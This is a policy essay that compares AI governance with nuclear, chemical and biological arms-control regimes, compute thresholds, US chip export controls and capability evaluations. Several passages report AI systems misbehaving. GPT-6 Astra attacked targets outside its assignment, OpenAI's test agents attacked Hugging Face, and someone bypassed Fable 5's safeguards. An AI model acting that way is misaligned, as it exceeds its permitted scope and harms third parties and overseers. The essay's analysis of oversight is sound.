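Advanced chips are the closest thing AI has to uranium. They are physical objects that an inspector can count, and very few companies can make them. TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the best ones with machines from one Dutch company, ASML. But in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, an essay for AI Frontiers, Horowitz and Kahn (2025) argue that governments cannot withhold any ingredient of AI as they withhold plutonium and enriched uranium. Smugglers have reportedly taken large numbers of advanced Nvidia chips to China despite American export controls, and Chinese companies may eventually learn to make their own. Better methods also let developers do more with the chips they have.

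The last point damages the comparison most. The IAEA's figure of 8 kilograms of plutonium has remained a useful guide for decades. But if the uranium needed for a bomb fell by two-thirds each year, as computing needs do in an estimate that Scher and colleagues cite, 25 kilograms would become about 100 grams in five years, and the IAEA's accounts would soon be useless for finding a diversion.

Trained models fit the nuclear comparison even less well than chips. Hatz reports that Sastry and colleagues, who favour controls on computing power, admit that chips are harder to detect than radioactive material and that a release of model weights has no real nuclear parallel. The theft of a kilogram of plutonium leaves the closing stock a kilogram short, but the IAEA's formula would show nothing missing if someone copied a model's weights, because the owner would still have them.

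AI also has no step like enrichment that separates civil from military work. The nearest equivalent is probably further training for military tasks, but this can take far less computing than the original training and, unlike enrichment, leaves no particles that inspectors could collect from surfaces.

Horowitz and Kahn also object more broadly that AI is a general-purpose technology and "not a weapon at all". They argue that its value rises gradually with performance, whereas even one crude nuclear bomb changes a country's position. They would rather improve existing regulators and standards bodies, such as the International Civil Aviation Organization. Their argument works well against treating all AI as a weapon, but it is less convincing for models that can do what OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face.

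People who know nuclear diplomacy have doubts too. In July 2026 the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, opposed global control of AI, according to RIA Novosti's *Гросси выступил против глобального контроля над искусственным интеллектом* (2026). After the same interview, Parlamentskaya Gazeta, another Russian outlet, described him as merely sceptical. That October, Vadim Kozyulin of Russia's Diplomatic Academy told Lenta.ru that states were unlikely to create an IAEA for AI because the spread of the technology is hard to control.

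Some defenders accept these differences and make a narrower claim. Baker, one of the researchers in Hatz's review, compared AI with the history of nuclear arms control and concluded that verification could become about as manageable as it was for nuclear weapons. Inspectors would have to concentrate on things they can check, especially chips, and governments would have to develop the methods before they need them. Baker's argument depends on finding hidden computing power rather than determining what a program is for, so it supports limits on large training runs better than limits on military use.

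In *UN Approaching AI From Wrong Side*, Accascina (2026) uses the IAEA mainly as an example of inspectors working where others make a dangerous technology. Britain and the United States already test leading models under voluntary agreements with the developers, and Accascina asks why the UN's other 191 members should not have the same assurance. They could not build such a system alone, so they would need an international body, as countries without nuclear programmes need the IAEA. This argument does not depend on chips resembling uranium. But the leading AI companies are mostly in the United States and China, which as nuclear-weapon states never had to accept full IAEA inspections at home. The assurance Accascina wants would require both countries to give an AI agency more access than they have given the IAEA.

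Hatz argues that the comparison can be useful even where it fails, because a nuclear policy that would not work for AI still offers a lesson. Her review includes Hickey's proposal that engineers make permitted and restricted AI systems easier to tell apart, so that inspectors could check them later. Hickey draws on a 1987 treaty that banned a class of American and Soviet missiles. The proposal might work for a drone's targeting software. In a general-purpose model, however, engineers would have to create a difference that uranium has naturally, and an army could remove that difference from its own copy of the model.

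## How does the ban on chemical weapons reach weapons work inside a civil industry?

The chemical industry resembles AI more closely than the nuclear industry does, because ordinary companies around the world make the ingredients of chemical weapons and use them in products such as ink, pesticides and medicines. No authority could own that industry or keep its materials scarce. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, instead bans the weapons and provides for inspections of civil factories.

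The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, employs the inspectors. According to Defense News' *Leaders wrestle with a potent mix* (2024), the convention covers 193 countries, and the OPCW has overseen the destruction of all the stockpiles they declared. Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan have not signed the convention.

### The general purpose criterion

Article II of the convention defines a chemical weapon mainly by purpose. In the text that the OPCW publishes, toxic chemicals and their precursors (the ingredients for making them) are chemical weapons "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention". Lawyers call this rule the general purpose criterion. The article does not list the forbidden purposes. It lists the permitted ones, and everything else is forbidden:

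- industry, farming, research, medicine and other peaceful purposes
- protection against toxic chemicals and chemical weapons, such as testing gas masks
- military purposes that do not use a chemical's toxicity as a method of warfare, such as fuelling rockets
- law enforcement, including riot control

The test does not depend on who has the chemical. An army may keep poisonous rocket fuel, while a private company that makes nerve gas for a terrorist group is making a chemical weapon. Nor does the chemical have to be exotic. Towns disinfect drinking water with chlorine, but chlorine was a chemical weapon when Syrian forces dropped cylinders of it on towns during the civil war. (The OPCW's investigators, whom member states empowered in 2018 to name culprits, blamed the Syrian air force for several of these attacks.)

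People could evade a definition based on intention by lying, so Article II also requires the "types and quantities" of a chemical to fit the permitted purpose. *Fundamental Provisions*, from India's national authority for the convention (NACWC), explains that this objective condition guards against abuse of the test of intent. Suppose a laboratory says it keeps ricin, a plant poison, for cancer research. A few milligrams would fit that explanation but half a tonne would not, and an inspector can check the amount without knowing what the director intends.

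Countries can still dispute what the permitted purposes cover. In October 2002, Russian forces pumped an anaesthetic gas into a Moscow theatre where gunmen were holding hostages, and more than 120 hostages died. Russia regarded this as law enforcement. The convention's members took until December 2021 to decide that spraying such chemicals does not count as law enforcement. A treaty on military AI that exempted law enforcement could lead to similar disputes, particularly in countries where soldiers do police work.

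### From purposes to lists

Because inspectors could not visit everyone who owns a toxic chemical and ask what it is for, the annexes to OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention* sort the chemicals of most concern into three lists, called schedules. Those who make or use these chemicals have duties that depend on the amount. A fourth category covers factories that make large amounts of unlisted organic chemicals.

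| Category | Examples | Declare above | Inspect above | Notice and length of visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1: little or no permitted use | Sarin, mustard gas, ricin | Almost any production | Almost any production | 24 hours; length depends on the risk |
| Schedule 2: no large commercial production | Thiodiglycol, a precursor of mustard gas | 1 tonne a year | 10 tonnes a year | 48 hours; up to 96 hours on site |
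| Schedule 3: often made in large commercial quantities | Phosgene, hydrogen cyanide | 30 tonnes a year | 200 tonnes a year | 120 hours; up to 24 hours on site |
| Other production facilities | Most unlisted organic chemicals | 200 tonnes a year, or 30 tonnes of one containing phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine | 200 tonnes a year | 120 hours; up to 24 hours on site |

The Schedule 2 limits in the table apply to precursors. A few highly toxic chemicals on the same list have much lower limits. A country may hold no more than one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals in total for research, medicine or protection. Laboratories that make less than 100 grams of these chemicals a year for research or medicine need not declare their production.

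These limits balance a chemical's danger against its civil use. The more a chemical matters to ordinary industry, the more of it a factory can make before anyone has to report it. The last row reaches furthest into civil industry because it covers factories that might not make any listed chemicals. Inspectors visit them mainly to check that nobody is using the equipment to make Schedule 1 chemicals.

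The schedules determine where inspectors look, but the convention states expressly that they do not define chemical weapons. It bans weapons according to their purpose and directs routine inspections according to the chemicals a site handles and what the site could make. This keeps the ban broad without giving inspectors a reason to enter every workshop that uses solvent.

The ban also limits the number of inspections. A site that makes Schedule 2 or 3 chemicals or falls in the fourth category can receive at most two routine inspections a year. For Schedule 3 and the fourth category together, a country can receive at most three inspections a year plus 5% of the number of sites it has declared, up to a maximum of 20. A country with 200 such sites would have at most 13 inspections a year, so an average site could expect one about every 15 years. In the years before the Covid pandemic, the OPCW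 carried out about 240 industry inspections a year worldwide. This is a light burden for companies, but it gives the OPCW little chance of catching a factory that makes something illegal for a few weeks and then cleans up.

### A routine inspection

Thiodiglycol shows how the system treats a chemical with both civil and military uses. It is a solvent for inks and dyes, but one reaction turns it into mustard gas, which blisters the skin and lungs. Iraq bought large amounts of it from Western companies in the 1980s and used mustard gas against Iranian troops and Iraqi Kurds.

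An ink company that uses 12 tonnes of thiodiglycol a year has to tell its government how much it used, what for, and how much it expects to use next year, because it uses more than one tonne. The government passes this declaration to the OPCW. The treaty binds only states, so each state needs a national law to make its companies cooperate. In Britain this is the Chemical Weapons Act 1996, under which the energy department, DESNZ, handles the declarations.

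Because the company uses more than 10 tonnes, inspectors will also visit. Government escorts may accompany them, and the plant's staff first brief them for up to three hours. The inspectors then follow the thiodiglycol through the plant, from delivery and storage to the pipes, reaction vessels and waste. They may not operate the equipment. They compare purchase records with the amount of ink produced, and they can question staff while host government officials listen.

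Plant staff normally take the samples while the inspectors watch, and may keep part of each one. Where possible, the inspectors analyse the samples on site, looking for mustard gas and for any listed chemical that the company has not declared. At the end of the inspection, they give the government their preliminary findings, and within 10 days they write a confidential report.

Inspectors never have to establish what the managers intended. If three tonnes of thiodiglycol are missing, or a sample contains mustard gas, the company has to explain why. The OPCW compares what a company declares with what inspectors find, much as the IAEA accounts for uranium, but it does so far less often and less exactly.

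The thresholds leave gaps. An ink company that used 900 kilograms a year would not have to declare anything, although that is enough to make a good deal of mustard gas. Making the gas would still be illegal, but the company would not be routinely inspected. The convention closes another route to these weapons by forbidding members to trade Schedule 2 chemicals with countries outside it.

Companies also worry that inspections will expose their recipes. The convention's Confidentiality Annex requires the OPCW to request only the information it needs and forbids inspectors to record unrelated things they see. Its staff sign secrecy agreements that last until five years after they leave. Plans and photographs needed only for inspecting one plant can be kept locked up there. But the annex also exempts the OPCW from liability for leaks by its staff, so a company whose recipe leaked this way could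 not claim compensation from the organisation.

### A challenge inspection

Routine inspections go to declared factories. To deal with hidden ones, any member may ask the OPCW to inspect any place in another member's territory, including a military base. The host has no right to refuse. The treaty's timetable, reproduced in the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, runs as follows:

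1. The accusing state names the place and explains which rule it thinks the host has broken. The OPCW's Executive Council, a committee of member states, has 12 hours to stop the inspection, but only if three-quarters of its members consider the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty.
2. The host hears of the inspection at least 12 hours before the team lands. Within 12 hours of the landing, it must begin recording the vehicles that leave the site.
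3. If the host dislikes the boundary that the accuser has drawn around the site, it can propose another that encloses the whole of it. Inspectors reach the site within 36 hours and have up to 72 more to negotiate. Meanwhile they watch the exits and may take air and soil samples from outside.
4. The host must let them in no later than 108 hours after they landed. They can then stay for up to 84 hours.
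5. The team sends the OPCW's head a preliminary report within 72 hours of returning to its office. The Council later decides whether the host broke the treaty and whether the accuser abused its right, in which case the accuser may have to pay some of the costs.

Inside the site, the inspectors work under managed access, which lets the host protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons. The host may remove papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It may limit sample analysis to checking for listed chemicals or their breakdown products. It can also ask inspectors to choose a few buildings at random, or let only one inspector into a particularly sensitive room.

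In return, a host that withholds something must make "every reasonable effort" to answer the inspectors' question by another method. For example, it might lift part of a shroud or let an inspector look into a locked room from the doorway. A state may use managed access to protect national security, but not to hide a breach of the convention.

The convention's procedure for challenge inspections is carefully balanced, but no state has ever used it. The United States has repeatedly accused Iran of breaking the convention, which Iran denies, and Cuba has accused the United States of breaking it at Guantánamo Bay. Neither accuser asked for an inspection. Governments probably fear revealing their intelligence sources, or sending inspectors who find nothing and so appear to clear the suspect. Officials and analysts have long worried that the power will stop deterring anyone if states never use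 it. Members of an AI authority with the same power might be just as reluctant to use it.

### Biological weapons without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention has a similar test of purpose but no inspectorate. It opened for signature in 1972 and has 187 members, according to *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024). Its first article bans germs and toxins of types and in quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". A vaccine company may therefore grow anthrax bacteria, and an army may grow them to test protective suits. Members are supposed to exchange information about their laboratories every year, but nobody is assigned to check it.

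The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention and then ran a huge secret weapons programme, partly through a civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the truth came out only in the 1990s.

In 1991, the members of the Biological Weapons Convention set up a group of experts to study methods of verification. Members then negotiated a protocol, and by 2001 they had a draft with compulsory declarations, visits to laboratories, investigations of suspected breaches and a new organisation to carry them out. The United States rejected the draft that July, and the negotiations collapsed.

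American officials argued that the protocol would not catch cheats, because weapons work uses the same equipment as ordinary biology and a small laboratory can hide it. They also feared that visits would expose drug companies' trade secrets and American biodefence work, and that the protocol would weaken export controls. These objections are compatible, since inspectors could be intrusive at honest, declared laboratories and still never find a hidden one. But supporters wanted the protocol to make cheating riskier, and did not expect certainty. Without it, a state that suspects a breach has no inspectorate to send.

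On most of these points AI is closer to germs than to chemicals. A few bacteria can grow into a large stock within days, so an inspector learns little from the amount found on one visit, and copying a model is even faster. The main advantage of AI for an inspector is that training a frontier model requires a large number of chips, while growing germs requires nothing as scarce.

### What could carry over to AI

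The convention already covers some military-relevant AI. It defines toxic chemicals "regardless of their origin or of their method of production", so a state that used a model to develop a new nerve gas for war would break the convention. In principle, another member could demand a challenge inspection of the data centre. Defense News reports that Hong Li of the OPCW warned in 2024 that language models might make instructions for chemical weapons easier to find. The OPCW also planned a two-year working group on AI, starting in 2025.

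Drafters of treaties on other dangers could copy the convention's combination of a broad ban and narrower lists. A treaty might forbid anyone to use any AI model for certain purposes, and require inspections only for listed kinds of models, chips or data centres. The software company in the earlier example would declare its model if it was on a list, and inspectors would check specific facts about it. A small developer would have no paperwork but would still break the law if it built a weapon.

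*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) argues that the chemical weapons regime works even where production is easy to conceal and harmful use is hard to distinguish from legitimate use. Syria complicates this claim. It joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and gave up the stockpile it declared, but the OPCW could not confirm that the declaration was complete, and Syrian forces later used sarin. The regime has been better at destroying weapons that states admit to having than at detecting hidden ones.

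*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites Ramiah and colleagues, who consider the control of chemical precursors a strong analogy for the control of computing power. The analogy holds in that precursors and chips are both physical goods with mainly civil uses. But inspectors who found a tonne of thiodiglycol missing would have reason to suspect that someone was making mustard gas, while a thousand missing chips would not show them what the chips were being used for.

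The condition about quantities is harder to apply to AI. A chemical inspector can use it to test a claim about purpose, because half a tonne of ricin is more than any research requires. But a bank and an army may each run thousands of copies of the same model to look for software flaws, so counting the copies would not show which organization was preparing an attack.

Lists also take time to change. In March 2018, attackers in the English city of Salisbury poisoned a former Russian spy, Sergei Skripal, with a Novichok, one of a family of nerve agents that Soviet chemists had developed decades earlier. The agent was not on any of the schedules. Members agreed to add such agents to Schedule 1, and the change took effect in June 2020. The general purpose criterion already made the weapon illegal, but the Schedule 1 rules did not apply to it until then.

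Even when no state objects, the procedure can take about a year. The Council has up to 90 days to make a recommendation, members then have 90 days to object, and the change normally takes effect 180 days after the OPCW announces its approval. At the rate of progress that Scher and colleagues cite, a limit on computing power would be three times too high by the time it came into force. A developer can also retrain a listed model in days to do something its entry does not cover.

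Drafters could write broader entries. The first item in Schedule 1 covers a family of related molecules, including sarin, so a chemist cannot escape it by changing a few atoms. An AI list could describe models by what they can do rather than by name. This would be better than a list of products, but the authority would have to retest each model after every important change. It would also never get to test a copy that someone retrained in private.

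Managed access would also need rethinking. The host of an inspection at a chemical plant can log off its computers without hiding much, because the evidence is usually in the pipes and the soil. In a data centre, the same step would hide most of what the inspectors came to see, unless they had some technical way to check it without reading everything. The 108 hours before entry would matter more too. Chemicals can leave traces after a clean-up, but a developer could delete a model, or send it elsewhere over the internet, while the inspectors were still outside checking vehicles. The present rules also bar inspectors from searching people who leave, any of whom could carry a model out on a drive.

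The chemical ban also depends on its members' agreement that nobody should use poison as a method of warfare, which let them define the forbidden purpose by listing the few things still allowed. States have reached no such agreement about AI. Most armed forces intend to keep using it, so an equivalent list would have to permit a great deal of weapons work. It would be easier to name particular forbidden uses, such as designing biological weapons. In September 2025, Ahmet Üzümcü, a former head of the OPCW, joined more than 200 public figures and scientists in asking governments to agree on such "red lines" by the end of 2026, with strong enforcement, according to CoinGeek's *Over 200 leaders, experts demand global 'red lines' for AI use*. Governments would have to agree on the forbidden uses before inspectors could apply a test of purpose.

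## Could a threshold of computing power or capability mark the boundary?

A threshold would let governments avoid arguing about which purposes to forbid. An inspector can count the chips used in a training run, or test what the finished model can do, without asking what anyone intends. But the models above the threshold may not be the ones that matter to armed forces.

### Two models and a formula

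Engineers estimate training compute with a short formula:

*Training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens*

Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. Tokens are small pieces of training data, such as parts of words or patches of a picture. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how each parameter should change. Multiplying the number of parameters by the number of tokens, and then by six, therefore gives a rough estimate of the computing used in training. The estimate leaves out failed runs and some kinds of post-training, but most proposed thresholds are powers of ten, so it usually shows whether a model is above or below one.

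Suppose one company trains a general model that writes text and code for banks and hospitals, and another trains a small model that picks out vehicles for an armed drone.

| | General model | Targeting model |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 10^11 | 3 × 10^8 |
| Training tokens | 1.5 × 10^13 | 10^10 |
| Training compute | 9 × 10^24 operations | about 2 × 10^19 operations |
| Time on one chip doing a thousand trillion operations a second | about 285 years | about 5 hours |

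The civil model takes about 500,000 times as much computing to train as the targeting model. Hausenloy and colleagues would ban training above 10^24 operations, which would stop the civil model but not the targeting model. Even the strictest limit in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, 10^22 operations, is more than 500 times what the targeting model uses.

Lowering the threshold to 10^19 operations would cover the weapon, but also the work of many hobbyists and students. A good gaming card performs about 100 trillion operations a second, so its owner could train the targeting model at home in about two days. No inspectorate could keep track of every computer that powerful.

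Drafters could set different thresholds for different subjects. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations, but set the threshold at 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. A treaty could likewise set a very low threshold for models trained mainly on pictures of military vehicles. Inspectors would then need to see the training data to know which threshold applied, and a developer could avoid the lower one by adding unrelated pictures until military vehicles were no longer the main subject.

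A computing-power threshold makes more sense for AI that could give a state a decisive military advantage. A model that could find flaws in most of an enemy's networks would probably be large and general, and it might well be the same model that banks use. In that case it would be right for the threshold to cover that model, but the authority would then be regulating banks' software.

### Thresholds that go out of date

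Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given ability falls to a third of its previous level each year, as developers find better methods. Such estimates are uncertain, so the table below also shows a faster rate, at which the requirement falls to a sixth each year. Both columns start with the general model.

| Years from now | Computing needed if methods improve 3 times a year | If they improve 6 times a year |
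|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 × 10^24 | 9 × 10^24 |
| 1 | 3 × 10^24 | 1.5 × 10^24 |
| 2 | 1 × 10^24 | 2.5 × 10^23 |
| 3 | 3.3 × 10^23 | 4.2 × 10^22 |

Under a fixed limit of 10^24 operations, a developer could lawfully build an equally capable model in two to three years at the slower rate, and in less than two years at the faster one. After three years at the slower rate, a run just below the limit could match one that takes 2.7 × 10^25 operations today. At the faster rate, it could match one that takes 2.2 × 10^26, which is more than the 10^26 that the biggest runs of 2025 probably passed.

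The authority could keep lowering the limit. To keep it at the same level of capability for three years, the authority would have to lower it from 10^24 to about 3.7 × 10^22, or to 4.6 × 10^21 at the faster rate, and each reduction would bring more universities and small companies within its remit. Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, accepts that this approach would eventually stop working. He warns in Persuasion that within a few years superintelligence might take so few resources that nobody could monitor its development, and he treats this as a reason to ban it soon.

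These rates are averages, and progress may slow. Some new methods save a lot of computing in large runs but little in small ones. But even if progress were much slower, the threshold would need regular revision, which would be difficult under a treaty that requires every member's consent to change it.

### Chip export controls as a trial

The United States has been testing a limit based on inputs since October 2022, when it restricted exports of advanced chips to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2022), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, gave mainly military reasons. It said China was using advanced computing to speed up military decisions, run autonomous systems and design nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles. It also objected to China's surveillance of its own citizens.

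The bureau already had limits by actor and by purpose. Between 2015 and 2021 it put 28 Chinese organisations on a trade blacklist, several of them for links to the armed forces or nuclear weapons work. Other rules generally applied only when Americans knew they were helping a forbidden project. The bureau thought those rules were losing their effect because China deliberately combines civil and military research, which makes it hard to tell what an item is for. The government turned to limits on inputs largely because it could no longer rely on purpose. Under the 2022 rule, Americans who help China make the most advanced chips need a licence "even when the precise end use of such items cannot be determined".

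The US government's 2022 rule restricted a data-centre chip only if it exceeded two limits, one on processing speed and one on how fast it exchanged data with other chips. Nvidia, the leading designer, soon offered Chinese customers versions of its chips with slower connections. In October 2023 the government dropped the limit on connection speed and relied on processing power alone, as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* explains.

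The rule uses total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An Nvidia H100 performs about 1,000 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 16,000, more than three times the main limit of 4,800. A second limit applies to performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area. The law firm Baker McKenzie points out that without this second limit, a buyer could have combined many small chips to get the power of one restricted chip.

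The 2023 rules also set a lower band, starting at a TPP of 1,600 for the denser chips. The bureau wanted to cover chips below the old limits that were "still useful for training advanced AI with military applications", according to Export Compliance Daily. Nvidia responded with the H20, whose TPP was just under 2,400, where restrictions began for chips of its density. The H20 was slow at training but had fast memory, which helps in running a finished model. In April 2025 the government required a licence for the H20 too. For two and a half years, designers had built chips to fit what the current rule measured, and officials had then changed the rule.

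### Civil buyers and Chinese companies

Regulators cannot tell from a chip's performance whether its buyer makes video games or missiles. The 2023 rules exempted chips for consumer products, though exporters must notify the government about a few powerful gaming chips. Data-centre chips are not exempt. The controls apply to any company headquartered in China, including its foreign branches, so an online shop needs the same licence as a weapons laboratory. In 2022 the bureau planned to refuse most applications.

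That policy lasted until December 2025, when President Trump allowed Nvidia to sell China the H200, whose TPP is about the same as the H100's and more than three times the main limit. The US government approved nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies between then and May 2026, according to Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips*. Khaleej Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave feedback to US* (2026) reports that thousands were for Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and the carmaker BYD, all of which the Pentagon lists as allegedly military-backed. A university with close ties to the Chinese army also bought H200s in October, although it was on the blacklist.

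Smugglers supplied more. In March 2026, American prosecutors charged three people linked to the server maker Super Micro with diverting about $2.5 billion of technology to China. Chinese companies could also legally rent chips in other countries, and these provided an estimated 24% of China's AI computing power, according to a think-tank report cited in Mint's *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI*. The bureau had earlier advised that its rules did not cover renting out computing power, because the owner ships nothing to the customer, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

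### The rule of November 2026

A rule in force since 19 November 2026 covers much of this rental trade. Suppliers anywhere in the world need a licence to send advanced American chips to a data centre if they know it will provide more than 12 million TPP to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the figure can also apply to several linked data centres together. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports a TechCrunch calculation that 12 million TPP equals about 750 H100 or H200 chips.

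At full speed, which real training runs never reach, 750 H100s would take more than four months to train the general model and less than half a minute to train the targeting model. Under such a threshold, a Chinese company could therefore rent enough computing power to train the targeting model thousands of times without the data centre needing a licence, while a company building a large chatbot might have to wait for one.

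The rule's one large exemption depends on purpose. A data centre that reports certain information needs no licence for computing it provides only for commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos to show people. Asianet Newsable's *US Tightens Restrictions On Remote Access To Advanced AI Computing Power* notes that the exemption excludes any system that can generate new content. The exemption makes things easier for online shops and social media companies, but it requires a data centre to know what its customers are doing with the chips.

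Data centres also have to know who their customers are. If a data centre cannot or will not provide enough information, the government presumes that the chip supplier knew it needed a licence, according to The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes that chips already installed abroad can come under the rule when their use changes. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies on this scale have 90 days to obtain a licence, but the bureau has not explained how it will decide "case by case". The rule also requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the government suspects diversion. Shipments to American companies there are exempt if the supplier reports them.

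By late 2026, the United States had combined its input limit with tests of nationality and purpose. The reasons for the controls had also broadened. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) cites national security as the reason for the rule, alongside a commitment to spread American technology around the world. John Moolenaar, who chairs Congress's Select Committee on the CCP, welcomed the rule partly because it would "help protect America's lead in the AI race" (*Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026), which is a commercial aim as well as a military one.

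China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures and said the rule violated understandings between the two countries' presidents, according to the Hindustan Times article *China plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia whiplash*. An international authority would need China as a member, so it could hardly use a threshold that China saw as a way to hold back Chinese companies.

The export controls are imperfect evidence of how a treaty would work, because one country imposed them on its main rival. A limit that applied equally to both might cause less resentment and smuggling, but an official still could not tell from a chip's speed what someone would do with it. The controls have probably slowed Chinese AI as a whole, including military AI, and they have done so by restricting civil companies too.

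### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 the US government also used export controls on a finished consumer product, with an order that made Anthropic switch off Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for 18 days. This was the first known use of such controls against a particular frontier model, according to National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026). The order applied to foreigners inside the United States as well as abroad, including Anthropic's own foreign staff.

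The US government's order did not explain the danger in detail, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic understood that someone had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards, essentially by asking the model to read a particular program and fix its flaws. It said the demonstration had found only a few minor, known flaws, which other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing the problem down, but if its description is right, the government treated a skill as dangerous even though programmers use it every day to repair software.

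Customers could have trouble finding out whether they were using the suspended models. Companies had built them into internal tools and automated agents, and some of those tools switched to the newest model automatically. *National Law Review* advised businesses to search their systems for hidden connections to the models. Such a search might have shown a hospital that a scheduling program relied on a model the government considered a security risk.

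The Commerce Department lifted the controls at the end of June, and access began to return on 1 July (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*). The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said in a post that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model (quoted in Republic World, *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5*). The department had in effect licensed a consumer product, although no published rule set out the requirements for approval. Anthropic accepts that a government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a transparent legal process based on technical facts.

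The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, issued in January 2025, would have controlled exports of the unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that the Trump administration never enforced it and that the November 2026 rule removed it. The U.S. government's only actual restriction on a frontier model was therefore a response to what the model could do, not to the size of its training run.

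### How testers measure a dangerous capability

A dangerous-capability evaluation begins with a specific harm. Testers work out how an attacker would cause it and which steps are hardest, then design tasks that require those steps. For biological weapons, they may ask the model about laboratory problems that an expert would find difficult, or compare how well novices plan an experiment with and without the model. For hacking, they can give the model a computer and a target and see how far it gets.

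The testers then try to get the model's best performance. They give it tools, let it work for longer, and switch off its filters or train it not to refuse, because anyone who stole the weights could do the same. Finally, they compare the score with a threshold, often the level a skilled person could reach. A high score is strong evidence that the model has the skill, but a low score is much weaker evidence that it doesn't, because the model might have scored higher with better tools.

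The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, built a simulated company network in which a complete attack takes 32 steps. In results published in March 2026, GPT-4o, a model from 2024, completed 1.7 steps on average, while Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, completed 9.8. Each model could use up to 10 million tokens for reasoning and acting. Raising the limit to 100 million tokens improved performance by as much as 59% and required no extra skill from the person running the attack.

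A month later, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview had completed all 32 steps in three of its ten attempts. This shows how quickly a model can cross a threshold. If a treaty had drawn the line at a complete attack on this network, no model would have crossed it in March. The result does not show that the model could break into a well-defended company, because the simulated network had no staff trying to stop the attack.

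A treaty's capability threshold would have to specify how much computing testers may use, because a model might fail at a dangerous task with 10 million tokens and succeed with 100 million. If the treaty fixed that amount, an army with more computing could get a dangerous performance out of a model that had tested below the threshold. If it did not, testers could keep adding computing until almost any strong model exceeded the threshold.

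AISI also tests what models do without being asked. In September 2026 it reported on an early version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with its hacking filters switched off. In simulated tests, the model attacked targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs, by tampering with software that those targets relied on. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 6.3% of runs. This may be the more important result for an authority worried about losing control of AI, but the 32-step attack matters more for one worried about military use, because a soldier would order the model to attack.

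Evaluations can themselves be dangerous. While OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills, the agents attacked Hugging Face. An international body that tested every strong model for such skills would need very secure laboratories, and governments would have to trust it with some of the most capable hacking tools in the world.

### The developers' own thresholds

AI companies already use capability thresholds to decide what precautions to take. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets two levels for hacking. A model is "High" if it removes existing obstacles to large-scale attacks, for example by automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It is "Critical" if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help.

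OpenAI first treated a model as High in hacking in February 2026, as a precaution. On 1 September it named GPT-6 Astra its first Critical model. Two days later it began releasing the model, with plans to offer it to paying ChatGPT users. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and OpenAI planned to give only a small group of testers access to the model's full abilities. An authority whose remit began at Critical would have covered only one OpenAI model, but that model was the company's main commercial product.

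Anthropic has one threshold for help with known chemical and biological weapons and a higher one for help with new ones. In June 2026 it judged that Mythos 5 had not reached the higher threshold, even though the model without its safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". These actors could presumably include a government's weapons programme. Deciding how much help is too much takes judgement, and here the company that wanted to sell the model made the decision.

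### A short list of capabilities

A treaty could limit the authority's remit to AI models with a few specified capabilities. Two candidates are giving substantial help with a biological, chemical or nuclear weapon, and attacking well-defended networks without human direction. Most governments would consider it dangerous for a stranger to have access to either. A model for reading X-rays or forecasting sales would have neither capability, however much computing power was used to build it, and would stay under civil regulation.

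The list would still miss the drone's targeting model, which cannot design a germ or break into a network. Adding a third entry for the ability to recognise military targets would bring in large numbers of small civil models. A model that finds people in thermal video can guide a rescue helicopter as well as an armed drone, and a civil model may need only brief further training to tell a tank from a tractor. Drafters would do better to deal with targeting software through the weapon that contains it.

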